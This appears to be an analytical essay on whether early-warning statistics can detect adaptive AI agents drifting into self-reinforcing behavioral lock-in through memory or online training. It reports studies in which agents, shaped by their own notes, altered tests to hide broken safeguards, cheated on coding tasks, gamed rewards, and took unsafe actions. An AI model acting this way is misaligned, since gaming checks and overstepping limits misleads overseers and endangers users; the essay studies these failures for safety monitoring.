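# Can early-warning statistics detect an adaptive AI sliding into behavioral lock-in?

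## Agents that change in use, and the case for early warning

Early-warning signals are changes in how a system fluctuates that can precede an abrupt shift from one lasting state to another. Ecologists and climate scientists look for them in lakes, fish stocks and ocean currents, mainly as a rise in variance (how widely measurements scatter around their average) and in autocorrelation (how closely each measurement resembles earlier ones). An adaptive agent is an AI system whose later behavior depends on its earlier activity, through stored memory or changed weights (the numerical parameters a model acquires in training). Such an agent might settle into behavioral lock-in, where a behavior reinforces itself, outlasts its original cause and resists ordinary correction. The question is whether the same statistics could be used to detect lock-in before it happens.

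A coding agent that maintains one company's software might see a test fail on Monday, rerun it with a longer time limit, and see it pass. The agent writes a note that longer limits fix failing tests. On Tuesday it starts a fresh session, reads the note, and lengthens the limit for another failing test. This works too, so it adds a second success to the note. A few weeks later the note lists a dozen successes, and the agent has almost stopped looking for faults in the code. Its record therefore contains almost no cases where looking would have been the better choice.

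The example is imaginary, but its parts are in everyday use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a feature called auto memory, which is on by default. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude saves notes for itself as it works, including build commands, debugging insights, style preferences, and workflow habits. It keeps what would be useful in a future conversation, and every later session on the same project loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes at the start. Claude treats the notes as context rather than as enforced settings, so a note influences behavior without determining it. The strength of that influence is the memory-to-behavior coupling, written κ. An agent with κ near zero would read the note about time limits and carry on as before.

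### Two channels of change

The weights of most language models in service do not change automatically with new interactions or feedback, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers. Persistent memory, the text or other records that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones, lets its behavior change while the weights stay fixed, because the model reads something different before it acts. If an operator erases these records, the old behavior should therefore return, unless the agent has meanwhile changed the files it works on.

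In Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (November 2026), William Hu reports a resurgence of agents of this kind over the preceding months and credits it to models with better judgment and lower costs. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5. An always-on agent spends most of its time asleep, until an event such as a scheduled task wakes it. It then opens a session, does the work, writes information about what happened to its stored state and goes back to sleep. The cycle repeats indefinitely, and each run starts from a record that earlier runs have written.

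A wrong entry in that record can trap an agent. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude play the video game Pokémon Red. Claude recorded a building's location incorrectly, and the note repeatedly led it into the same trap on the map. Models also differed in what they wrote down. The older Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately, filled 413 memory files in 10,000 steps and won one of the game's badges. Fable 5 kept nine files of strategies, plans and tested rules, and won four badges. Selective notes served the newer model better, but an error in a note about strategy would affect many more later decisions than an error in a note about one battle.

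Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, distinguish agents that rewrite their own memory from agents that only look things up. A bad entry in a database the agent cannot change spoils a single retrieval step, but when an agent rewrites its own memory, errors accumulate and repetition can reinforce a poor way of working, which they call procedural drift. Their conceptual analysis identifies where errors can compound but does not establish how often they do.

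Developers have also built corrections into the loop. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a research preview of dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored notes, extracts patterns and tidies the memory. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) lists correcting mistakes as one of its purposes. This worked in the Pokémon experiment, where the model compared its note with the original session log, found the error, rewrote the note and got through that stage of the game. The log happened to contain the right answer. For the coding agent with its dozen successes, the logs would mostly contain more successes, and extracting patterns from them might strengthen the habit.

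The other channel is the online update, which changes a model's weights using data gathered while the model is in use. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has updated its own model, Composer, this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, and turns the users' responses into reward signals. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, then adjusts all the weights. If the new version shows no significant regression on a set of tests, Cursor deploys it and the cycle repeats. Composer was still serving users in November 2026, when the monitoring site outages.live, in *Cursor* (2026), logged degraded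 service for version 2.5, but the outage notice doesn't show that the live training continues.

In this loop, the model being trained also produces the training data. Jackson and colleagues prefer this because data from an older version would raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. But Composer's behavior then also affects the data its successor learns from, and they report two cases where this went wrong. In the first, Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer sent an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Training then favored invalid requests on tasks Composer was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. In the second, part of the reward came from Composer's edits, and Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Because of a quirk in the reward function, this incentive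 never reversed, and the editing rate would have dropped steeply without intervention. The team noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

Both cases were drift, a lasting change in behavior that may or may not be reversible. They were not lock-in, because repairing the reward was enough to correct them.

Chen and colleagues model both channels as one loop. At step t, the agent is a bundle of weights, memory, tools and workflows. It carries out a task, and feedback from the outcome yields a set of possible updates. A selection rule picks one or none of them, based on how useful each looks and whether the agent has authority to make it. The chosen update produces the agent of step t + 1, which carries out the next task. They identify the selection step as a possible source of drift. An update that worked once is known to be useful only in that setting, and a rule that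 leaves out counterexamples can keep updates whose assumptions fail elsewhere. The coding agent's note about time limits is an update of this sort.

### A ball in a valley

An incentive that never reverses, like Composer's, pushes steadily in one direction. With reinforcing feedback, each step in a direction makes the next step in that direction more likely, as with the coding agent's growing tally. Damping feedback returns a system towards where it was, as when a user rejects a careless fix or a review corrects a false note. Whether a habit stays stable depends on the balance between reinforcing and damping feedback.

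A ball in a hilly landscape illustrates that balance. The ball's position represents some measured behavior, such as the share of failing tests for which the agent lengthens the time limit. The ground is sticky, so the ball rolls downhill and stops without overshooting. The floor of a valley is an attractor, a state to which the system returns after small disturbances, and the slopes leading down to it are its basin. Day-to-day variety in the agent's tasks jostles the ball, but it keeps rolling back. Another valley lies over the ridge, where the agent lengthens the limit nearly every time.

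If the first valley slowly grows shallower while the ball is still in it, the ball's average position may hardly change, but each push carries it further up the gentler slope and each return takes longer. The speed of return is the recovery rate, and its fall towards zero is critical slowing down. Eventually the valley floor and the ridge meet, the valley disappears, and the ball rolls into the next one. A bifurcation is a point at which the landscape changes in kind, as it does here when an attractor vanishes. Restoring the old conditions re-creates the first valley but does not bring the ball back, an effect called hysteresis.

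Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, a review of abrupt shifts in the Earth system, use an equation that puts the picture in exact form. Without its random disturbances, and with their choice of constants, it reads

dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ

where x is the state of the system and φ is an outside condition that changes slowly. The term x is the reinforcing feedback: the further the state lies from zero, the harder this term drives it outward. The term −x³ is the damping, which wins once x is large. While φ lies between about −0.385 and 0.385, the system has a high attractor and a low one, with an unstable point between them that marks the border of the two basins. When φ falls below −0.385 the high attractor vanishes and the state drops to the low one. Raising φ back to −0.3, or even to zero, does not undo the drop. The state climbs back only after φ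 has passed +0.385, because only then does the low attractor vanish in its turn.

For an agent, the slowly changing condition could be the number of notes that favor a habit, or κ itself if the agent comes to rely more on its memory. Unlike a lake, which receives its extra nutrients from the farms around it, an adaptive agent could flatten its own valley simply by working.

### Where the early-warning idea came from

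The mathematics predates its use for early warning. Robert May wrote about ecosystems with several stable states in 1977, and in 1984 C. Wissel published what the paper's title called a "universal law" of how long systems take to recover near thresholds. In 2004, Hermann Held and Thomas Kleinen showed that autocorrelation rises near a bifurcation in a model of the Atlantic overturning circulation. Two years later, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock found that variance also rises near a bifurcation in a lake model.

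*Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a review published in *Nature* in September 2009, brought these strands together. Its ten authors, including Scheffer and Bascompte, came from ecology, economics and climate science. Their central claim was that systems near a tipping point behave alike whatever they consist of, so an observer might detect an approaching shift without understanding its mechanism. They illustrated this with a model of a harvested population under random disturbance. At a maximum harvest rate of 1, far from collapse, the standard deviation of the population was 0.016 and the correlation between successive states was 0.76. At a rate of 2.6, close to collapse, they were 0.091 and 0.90.

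That generality makes the idea attractive for AI agents, whose inner workings are hard to model. But when the review was published, most work on the signals used simple models, although controlled experiments with lasers and nerve cells had confirmed that slowing down occurs at bifurcations. Scheffer and colleagues warned that a rare extreme event can throw a system into another state without any gradual approach to a threshold, and that a signal can also arise by chance or from an unrelated trend. They noted that misuse of the same folded-curve model had caused controversy in the 1970s. They recommended using the signals where there is already some reason to suspect that a critical transition is possible.

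### The argument in four premises

The case for early warning in an adaptive agent depends on four premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

1. **Lock-in happens because the agent's present behavior slowly loses stability.** The valley has to flatten while the agent is still in it. If one bad note or a sudden change of task carries the agent over the ridge, there is no flattening to detect.
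2. **Loss of stability raises autocorrelation and variance.** The link has to hold for a system that reads and writes text in separate sessions, as it does for the continuous models from which the theory comes.
3. **An observer can record an agent's behavior so that this rise shows.** A lake ecologist can measure the same chemical every day. An agent produces text and actions, which someone has to turn into a number at regular intervals, for instance with a probe, a fixed test question or task that the observer gives repeatedly. The number also has to track the behavior that is losing stability.
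4. **The resulting alarms are reliable and early enough to act on.** An alarm that often sounds for nothing will lose its audience, and one that sounds after the shift only confirms it. The operator needs enough time to correct the memory or restore an earlier checkpoint while the old behavior can still recover.

The sections that follow test each premise against the evidence for it and the objections to it.

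## What behavioral lock-in is and what has been observed

An early-warning signal has to be tied to a definite event. Behavioral lock-in can be such an event because an experimenter can test for each of the three parts of its definition. The first is feedback, which means the behavior leaves behind notes, files or training data that make it more likely later. The second is persistence, which means the behavior continues after whatever started it has gone. The third is resistance to correction, which means the behavior survives the measures a user or operator would ordinarily take, such as a new instruction, a rejected result or an edit to one note. Wiping the whole memory or restoring an old checkpoint doesn't count as ordinary correction, because it also discards everything useful the agent has learned.

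The coding agent's habit of lengthening time limits reinforces itself through the agent's tally of successes. Suppose the first test failure came from a slow server, which the company then replaces. If the agent keeps lengthening limits, the behavior has outlasted its cause. The behavior also resists correction if a user tells the agent to look for the fault first, and it complies for a day before returning to its habit.

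The cause in this example is the slow server, not the note. If the persistence test counted the notes as the cause, hardly any agent with fixed weights could pass it, because erasing the agent's memory would usually erase its habits too.

### What the tests exclude

Drift requires only one of the three properties, that the change lasts. Successful learning can have two of them. An agent that finds the right build command uses it, sees it work and records it again. It keeps using the command long after solving the problem that prompted the search. But if the build system changes and the command fails, an agent that has learned well drops it. Lock-in and learning can look identical until circumstances change, so it is hard to judge an agent from its record of successes.

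A persona designed to be stable also resists correction, often intentionally. For example, a developer may train a model to stay polite when insulted or to refuse certain requests however often users repeat them. The training and standing instructions that produce this behavior are still in place, and the agent's own activity does not maintain it.

A single bad memory entry can cause serious harm without a feedback loop. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models short memories about a user's private habits, followed by an unrelated professional task. One scenario pairs a habit of skimming novels with the task of merging a large product catalog, where the agent might choose a quick check of the data over a comprehensive one. With such memories, between 38% and 83% of the critical settings moved to worse values, compared with 5% to 12%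 with neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to produce the largest effect they could, so these are worst cases. The agents' choices did not add to the memory, and the behavior would have lasted only as long as the entries did.

A history written by someone else can have the same effect within one conversation. The dialogues in *MemTrapBench* (2026) establish a rule, follow it with unrelated turns and then pose a question to which the rule no longer applies. In one example, the task is to make 24 from 8, 2, 2 and 0. Without the history, a model finds 8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!), since 0! equals 1. After a history of puzzles that needed only basic arithmetic, it answers 8 × (2 + 2) − 0, which is 32. Cases like this become candidates for lock-in only when the agent copies its error into new entries, a loop modeled in a later section.

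### Three accounts of how a loop closes

Lock-in became a technical term in economics through W. Brian Arthur's 1989 article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) summarizes the idea that an inferior product most people already use can be worth more to the next buyer than a better rival. Users learn to get more out of the popular product, each new user makes it more valuable to the others, and large-scale production makes it cheaper.

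Arthur's simplest model has two technologies, A and B, and buyers who arrive in random order, some with a taste for A and some for B. A buyer who prefers B gets a value b from it and a smaller value a from A, plus an amount s for every earlier buyer of whichever one they choose. This buyer takes A anyway as soon as

n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier buyers. From then on everyone buys A, and each sale lengthens its lead. A government that wanted to bring B back would have to pay a subsidy that grows with every sale. For the coding agent, recorded successes take the place of earlier buyers, and a correction that would have worked in the first week may be too weak by the tenth. The model also leaves the outcome to the chance order of early arrivals, which is awkward for anyone hoping for a warning.

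*AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026) defines a similar failure for AI characters that live a simulated life day after day. At step t, the system assembles a context C from the character's current state S, its accumulated history and possible new events. A language model uses C to generate the next piece of the character's life, Y. The system then extracts evidence R from Y and uses it to revise S. Li calls the character self-locked if there is an attractor A such that, when S is in A, C fills with material from A, Y stays in A, R supports A, and the next state is in A again, even when new events could have led elsewhere. The repetition is in what happens and not necessarily in the wording, so a character can postpone the same decision for a month while describing each day in new sentences.

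Li ran eight models through 40 simulated days each, producing 1,600 events. Over a rolling five-day window, categories of action repeated at average rates of 95.2% to 97.6%. When the same events were grouped by broader theme, the rates were 79% to 88%. In a trial with one model, more random sampling did not fix the repetition. It changed how often each kind of action occurred but added no new kinds. A proprietary method cut repetition of themes from 61.8% to 39.4% in a 40-day comparison. Li's company sells the system and withholds the details.

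The figures do not settle the feedback test because they do not separate the two causes to which Li attributes self-locking. One is the weight of the accumulated state, and the other is a model's tendency to generate likely, routine events. Even a model with no memory might have its character visit the same café every morning. Separating these causes would require a comparison in which the model writes each day without seeing the earlier ones.

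*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proves a theorem about when a loop of this kind traps a group in a false belief. In the paper's model, N agents, which may be people or AI systems, estimate an unknown number μ. At every step, each agent takes its own noisy measurement and reads the others' current estimates, which it treats as independent evidence. But the others have already learned from that agent, so it counts its own evidence twice.

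The model tracks how confident each agent is, measured by precision, the inverse of the variance of its estimate:

q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

Here p lists the precision each agent has gained from its own measurements, which grows by a fixed amount per step, and q lists the precision each agent believes it has after counting what it has read. The matrix W records trust through its entries w_ij, the factors by which agent i scales agent j's stated confidence, with 0 for no trust and 1 for accepting it unchanged. The outcome depends on the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. In the long run, each round of reading multiplies the confidence already circulating by this factor. If it is below 1, every agent's estimate converges to the true value μ with probability 1. If it is above 1, at least one agent has zero probability of reaching the truth, and all of them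 do if W is invertible.

A single agent that rereads its own conclusions shows why. Its matrix is a single number w, closely related to the memory-to-behavior coupling κ, and the behavior changes at exactly w = 1. With w = 0.9, the influence of an old conclusion fades, measurements from the distant past come to count equally, and their errors average out. With w = 1.1, each measurement ends up with about 91% of the weight of the one before it, so the earliest ones dominate permanently. However long the agent keeps measuring, its estimate is then no more accurate than the average of 21 measurements, while its stated confidence grows by about 10% a step.

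A single agent crosses that threshold only if it trusts its records more than their stated confidence warrants. In a group, much weaker trust is enough. For one AI adviser and N − 1 users who do not talk to each other, the condition becomes (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1, where λ₁ is the adviser's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the adviser. With 100 users, trust values just above 0.1 are enough. In numerical runs with (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ at 0.9, the group's belief moved towards the truth. At 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value.

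The theorem applies to agents that never notice the double counting. Qiu and colleagues point out that fact-checking and sources of knowledge outside the loop counteract it. The coding agent could get such outside knowledge by carefully examining one failing test, but its habit makes it do this less often.

### Stored experience and self-written notes

Most studies of working agents cover only part of this loop. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed agents that build up a store of experience while their weights stay fixed. After each task, the agent summarizes what it did in a short entry, and before each new task it retrieves the three most relevant entries. All the entries came from harmless tasks. The researchers periodically gave the agent harmful tasks from a separate collection and recorded the attack success rate,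 the share of these tasks that ended in the unsafe behavior.

In a simulated household, seven models worked through 269 harmless tasks, with a safety measurement every 20 steps. The attack success rate rose sharply at the start and then leveled off, and no model returned to its starting level. The rate rose from 21.2% to 27.9% for GPT-4o and from 15.6% to 24.5% for the small model Qwen3-8B. In a longer run of more than 800 steps on web tasks, Qwen3-32B went from about 52% to just over 55%. The size of that rise is uncertain because the test had 657 cases, so chance alone would move a single measurement by about two points. The rate stayed above its starting level throughout, which is stronger evidence than the size of the rise.

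In a control experiment, the researchers removed the retrieved entries and lengthened the standing instructions by the same amount. On a set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe responses was 37% at the start, 51% with the entries, and 38% with the longer instructions. The increase therefore came from the content of the entries rather than the length of the prompt. Most of the entries behind unsafe responses described how to get a task done, and retrieving more entries at once made the agent less safe.

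This is lasting drift, but the experiments do not establish lock-in. The agent's activity filled the store, and the store made the agent more ready to act. But the main runs contained no harmful tasks, so an unsafe act never produced an entry that favored the next one. In a further experiment, the researchers added records of harmful tasks that the agent had carried out, and the attack success rate kept rising. This supplied the missing link between past and future unsafe acts, although the researchers, not the agent, chose which kind of record went in. The leveling off does not show persistence either, because the supply of harmless tasks never stopped, and drift should not be expected to reverse while its cause continues. Records of refusals worked as a crude correction, holding the attack success rate down, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

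Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, ran an experiment close to the story of the coding agent. Their agents, which each kept a note from one session to the next, first worked on small programs in which the code was right and the test was out of date, so the proper repair was to update the test. Each agent then faced 50 cases in which the code contained a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gives an unknown role administrator rights, and a correct test caught the fault. In 82% of trials after ten sessions of proper repairs, Sonnet-5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% without a memory. Across five models, 79% of these alterations changed the expected value to the faulty one, the same repair that had been right before.

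The form of the memory made a large difference. When Liang and colleagues gave Sonnet-5 the raw transcripts of the same sessions, it hid the fault in under 1% of trials. In a related experiment, users told agents during minor chores to stop asking for confirmation. Of 599 notes the agents wrote about this, 93% were broader than the instruction. With its own notes loaded, Sonnet-4.6 took unsafe actions in about 80% of high-stakes tasks, up from under 1%. Fable-5 did so in only about 5%. How strongly memory affects behavior therefore varies greatly between models, and a summary can strengthen the effect by dropping the conditions under which a rule holds.

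The habit outlasted its cause, since the outdated tests were gone when the agents met the broken safeguards, but the researchers followed it for only one session. There is also some evidence that the habit resists instructions. The high-stakes tasks told agents to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, the prompt warned against cheating, but Opus-4.8's cheating still rose from 29% to 74% when it had its notes. These instructions were general, however, and nobody tried correcting the note itself. The agents also had no tool for writing to memory in the test sessions, so they could not record a hidden fault as another success, and the experiment could not show whether behavior driven by a note would strengthen that note.

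### Long sessions and exchanged memories

A long session might lock in a persona even without a memory file, because the model rereads its earlier turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 57 real sessions from two coding tools. They copied the conversation at several points and asked the model a test question in each copy, such as what its favorite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to an assistant's usual reserved manner. The drift gap is the score after meaningless filler of the same length minus the score after the real session. In one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30.

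Coding tools periodically compact a conversation, replacing the older part with a summary to save space. If the gap depended on details that a summary omits, compaction should have closed it. Instead, the altered manner persisted. Across 169 compactions, the average change was −0.03, within the ±0.08 range that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no effect.

Nearly all the models returned to their usual manner after Ding and colleagues inserted a short reminder. This was an exchange of about 78 tokens which stated that the model was an AI assistant without preferences of its own and included a plain answer. A reminder is an ordinary correction, so the behavior fails the correction test. It probably fails the feedback test too, because shuffled text from real sessions and text from unrelated sessions shifted the manner about as much as the model's actual history did. The size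 of the effect is also in doubt. The average gap over all 57 sessions was 0.165, and even its sign varied across five judge models.

Exchanging memories between agents separates the effects of memory from those of standing instructions. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) placed 50 agents in a simulated social network with no assigned goal. Each agent had a fixed persona and wrote its own memory. They ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, for a total of about 700 hours. At saved points, they gave one agent another's memory or persona, then gave both versions a battery of personality tests. Across the 20 pairs tested, either exchange moved the recipient's test results about 60% of the way towards the donor's, with memory having a slightly larger effect than persona. All 20 pairs shared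 one donor with a strongly authoritarian persona, so the figures may differ for milder personas.

An agent whose memory outweighs its assigned persona has a high κ, so a loop through memory could become strong. But changing the memory can also completely undo the old memory's effect on behavior. In the same experiment, Alisch and colleagues restarted a world with two agents' memories and conversations swapped, and each agent behaved like the other from its next turn.

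The same society contained a pattern that looks self-reinforcing. The longer two agents had been in contact, the more likely they were to stay in contact. After seven consecutive hours, the chance of continuing for another hour reached about 90%. Pairs that fell silent almost never resumed. Contact may have strengthened the tie, but it may also be that well-matched pairs last longer from the start and so make up a growing share of those that remain. Some of the same pairs formed repeatedly in separate worlds, more often than expected by chance, which suggests that matching is at least part of the explanation. The researchers did not remove whatever first brought a pair together, so we don't know whether the ties would have persisted without it.

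### A population that stayed locked

The most complete demonstration of lock-in comes from a group of agents with no individual memory. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) had 50 agents, all copies of the same model, choose between two opinions. At each step they picked one agent at random, showed it the current choices of all the others and asked it to choose again. They repeated this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

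One formula fitted the answers in almost every case. If m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to +1 when everyone holds the first, the probability that an agent chooses the first is

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to +1. The constant β measures conformity, the strength with which an agent follows the majority, and h measures the model's own bias towards one opinion. The group is at rest where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If conformity is weak, this equation has a single solution, on the side of the bias. If β is above 1 and the bias is small enough, it has three, two stable and one unstable between them, and the group can then settle against its own bias. Setting the slope of the curve equal to 1 gives the limit on the size of h:

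√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27. This is the landscape of two valleys again, with h in the role of the outside condition φ.

To test for hysteresis, De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. One trial used the model Gemma 3 27B and the opinions "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Without stubborn agents, the group started evenly split and settled on "gender self-identification". Adding 35 stubborn agents that argued for "biological sex classification" moved the group to that opinion, and it stayed there after they were removed. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the bias was too strong for a second stable state to exist, and even 225 stubborn agents moved the group only while they were present.

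The first of these groups passes all three tests. Each agent's answer adds to the majority that the next agent sees, so the behavior reinforces itself. The stubborn agents caused the behavior, and it continued without them. The researchers also gradually changed how many stubborn agents there were and which opinion they held. The group kept its opinion until the opposing share reached a critical value and then switched abruptly, so a few dissenters would not have corrected it. Across models and opinions, the switch happened close to where the theory predicted.

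The result describes a simplified population in which every agent saw all the others' opinions and had to choose one of two opinions. Lock-in was possible for more than 60% of Gemma's opinion pairs, about 60% of Gemini's and about 30% of ChatGPT's. The locked state is metastable, meaning that in a finite group a long enough run of chance answers would eventually end it. That state was stored in the group's current opinions, not in any agent's memory. A single agent that repeatedly reads 50 notes and rewrites one to match the majority would therefore follow the same equation, provided that it conformed to its notes as these models conformed to each other.

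### Loss of variety in the weights

Training can close a loop through the weights. Policy entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is high when many continuations are likely and zero when the model always produces the same one. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning without countermeasures drives entropy down steeply at an early stage, an effect known as entropy collapse. Performance and entropy followed a simple curve,

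R = −a·exp(H) + b

where R is the score on test problems, H is the entropy and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The model in effect trades variety for score. When H reaches zero there is nothing left to trade, and the score stops at b − a.

The mechanism is a feedback loop in which the model generates its own training examples, and an already likely answer that earns an above-average reward becomes more likely still. Rarer answers then appear in fewer examples and have fewer chances to earn a reward. Cui and colleagues traced the fall in entropy to the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage, which is how much better than average it turned out. When they limited updates for the small share of tokens with the highest covariance, entropy stayed up and scores improved.

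Entropy collapse thus passes the feedback test. There is a good argument that it would also pass the other two, because a model that never tries an alternative cannot be rewarded for it, even after the developer changes the reward. But these experiments prevented a collapse and did not try to reverse one, and they used a fixed reward for correct answers. With that reward, much of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was successful learning. A correction can still work before the variety runs out. When Cursor repaired Composer's reward, the model was presumably still making enough risky edits for the new reward to affect its behavior.

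### How quickly the changes came

The timing of the change limits how much warning is possible. In several of these studies the change was well under way by the first measurement. Zhao and colleagues measured safety every 20 steps, and much of the rise came early in a run of 269 tasks. A full run gives about 13 measurements, and only the first few come before the rise levels off. In *ContextEcho* the gap was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and then shrank slightly. More closely spaced measurements showed that some models shifted almost at once and others after tens of steps.

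Conflicting memories can cause harm within a single task. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) found that in web-browsing agents they had no effect on very short tasks, began to do harm at around five to seven steps, and had a steady effect in tasks of 15 steps. In the agent society, exchanged memories took effect on the next turn. There was no gradual loss of stability beforehand because the researchers had replaced the agent's state outright.

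Li's characters took longer, with all eight models passing 80% repetition by day 9 and 90% by day 11 of the 40 days. In the training runs that Cui and colleagues examined, roughly three quarters of the fall in entropy happened in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run. Entropy can be computed at every step, so even this short period allows many measurements.

Liang and colleagues varied the number of repair sessions before the test, so their results are the best evidence of how a habit builds up through notes. The table shows how often each model hid a broken safeguard.

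| Model | No memory | 1 session | 5 sessions | 10 sessions | 15 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-4.6 | 11.0% | 52.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Sonnet-5 | 3.2% | 54.2% | 80.7% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Opus-4.7 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 69.8% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Opus-4.8 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Fable-5 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

Both Sonnet models passed 50% after one session, so no statistic that depends on a series of sessions could have warned of the change. Opus-4.7 behaved normally after one session but had changed by the fifth, which leaves at most a few sessions for a warning. Opus-4.8 changed later and less consistently. Its rate was 41.2% after ten sessions and 17.8% after fifteen. This might mean the behavior was close to a threshold, but each figure is based on only six separately written notes, and one or two unusual notes could account for the difference.

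The copying method of Ding and colleagues lets an observer probe an agent many times at the same moment without disturbing it, so a model like Opus-4.7 could have faced hundreds of probes between its first session and its fifth. More probes at each moment would show more precisely how variable its behavior was. But the number of sessions would still limit what an observer can learn about how slowly the agent recovers from one session to the next.

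## How loss of stability shows in variance, autocorrelation and flickering

A few lines of algebra connect the flattening of a valley to statistics that an observer can compute. Suppose a behavior x changes at a rate f(x), which combines all the reinforcing and damping feedback, while random disturbances push it up or down. At the attractor x\* the feedbacks balance, so f(x\*) = 0. Let y = x − x\* be the distance from the attractor. While y is small, a straight line approximates f well, and its slope is negative because the system moves back towards x\*. Writing the slope as −λ gives

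dy = −λy dt + σ dW

where σ is the strength of the disturbances and dW stands for white noise, a stream of pushes that are independent of one another. This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and λ is the recovery rate. For the two-valley equation dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ, the slope works out at λ = 3x\*² − 1. With φ at zero, the high attractor is at x\* = 1 and λ is 2. As φ falls to −0.385, x\* slides down to 0.577 and λ reaches zero.

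### From recovery rate to autocorrelation and variance

Without noise, y shrinks as e^(−λt), so the fraction e^(−λΔt) of any disturbance is left after an interval Δt. With noise,

y(t + Δt) = e^(−λΔt) y(t) + ε

where ε is what remains of the disturbances that arrived in between. To get the correlation between successive measurements, multiply both sides by y(t) and take the average. The term with ε averages to zero because ε is independent of y(t). What is left is e^(−λΔt) times the variance, and dividing by the variance gives

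lag-1 autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt)

The variance V follows from a balance. Noise adds σ² to it per unit of time. The pull towards the attractor removes 2λV, since the square of a distance that shrinks at rate λ shrinks at rate 2λ. V stops changing when the two are equal:

V = σ²/(2λ)

Both results are standard. *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) and *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems* (Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues, 2026) start from them. As λ falls to zero, autocorrelation approaches 1 and variance grows without limit.

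The table follows a system whose recovery rate falls from 1.0 to 0.1 per day, with σ = 1 and one measurement a day.

| Recovery rate λ (per day) | Days to halve a disturbance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance | Distance left to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5.0 | 1% |

The last column applies to a fold bifurcation, where valley floor and ridge meet. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, give the recovery rate near a fold as proportional to the square root of the outside condition's remaining distance to it. Variance does rise as the fold approaches, but most of the rise comes late. When variance has doubled, three quarters of the distance is already gone, and when it has risen tenfold, 1% remains.

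The interval between measurements (Δt) affects autocorrelation but does not appear in the variance formula. In the same system, autocorrelation would rise from 0.001 to 0.50 with weekly measurements, and from 0.96 to 0.996 with hourly ones, a change that is easy to miss. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, recommend an interval shorter than the system's slowest recovery time.

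An agent that works in separate sessions can be modeled in discrete steps. If a fraction a of the deviation y(n) in session n carries over to the next session, then y(n + 1) = a·y(n) + ε. The lag-1 autocorrelation is a, and the variance is s²/(1 − a²), where s² is the variance of ε. Stability ends when a reaches 1. For an agent with fixed weights, a depends on how fully the agent records what it did and on the coupling κ. With no memory, a is zero. *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for discrete-step systems with many variables. The second premise can therefore hold for an agent that works in sessions.

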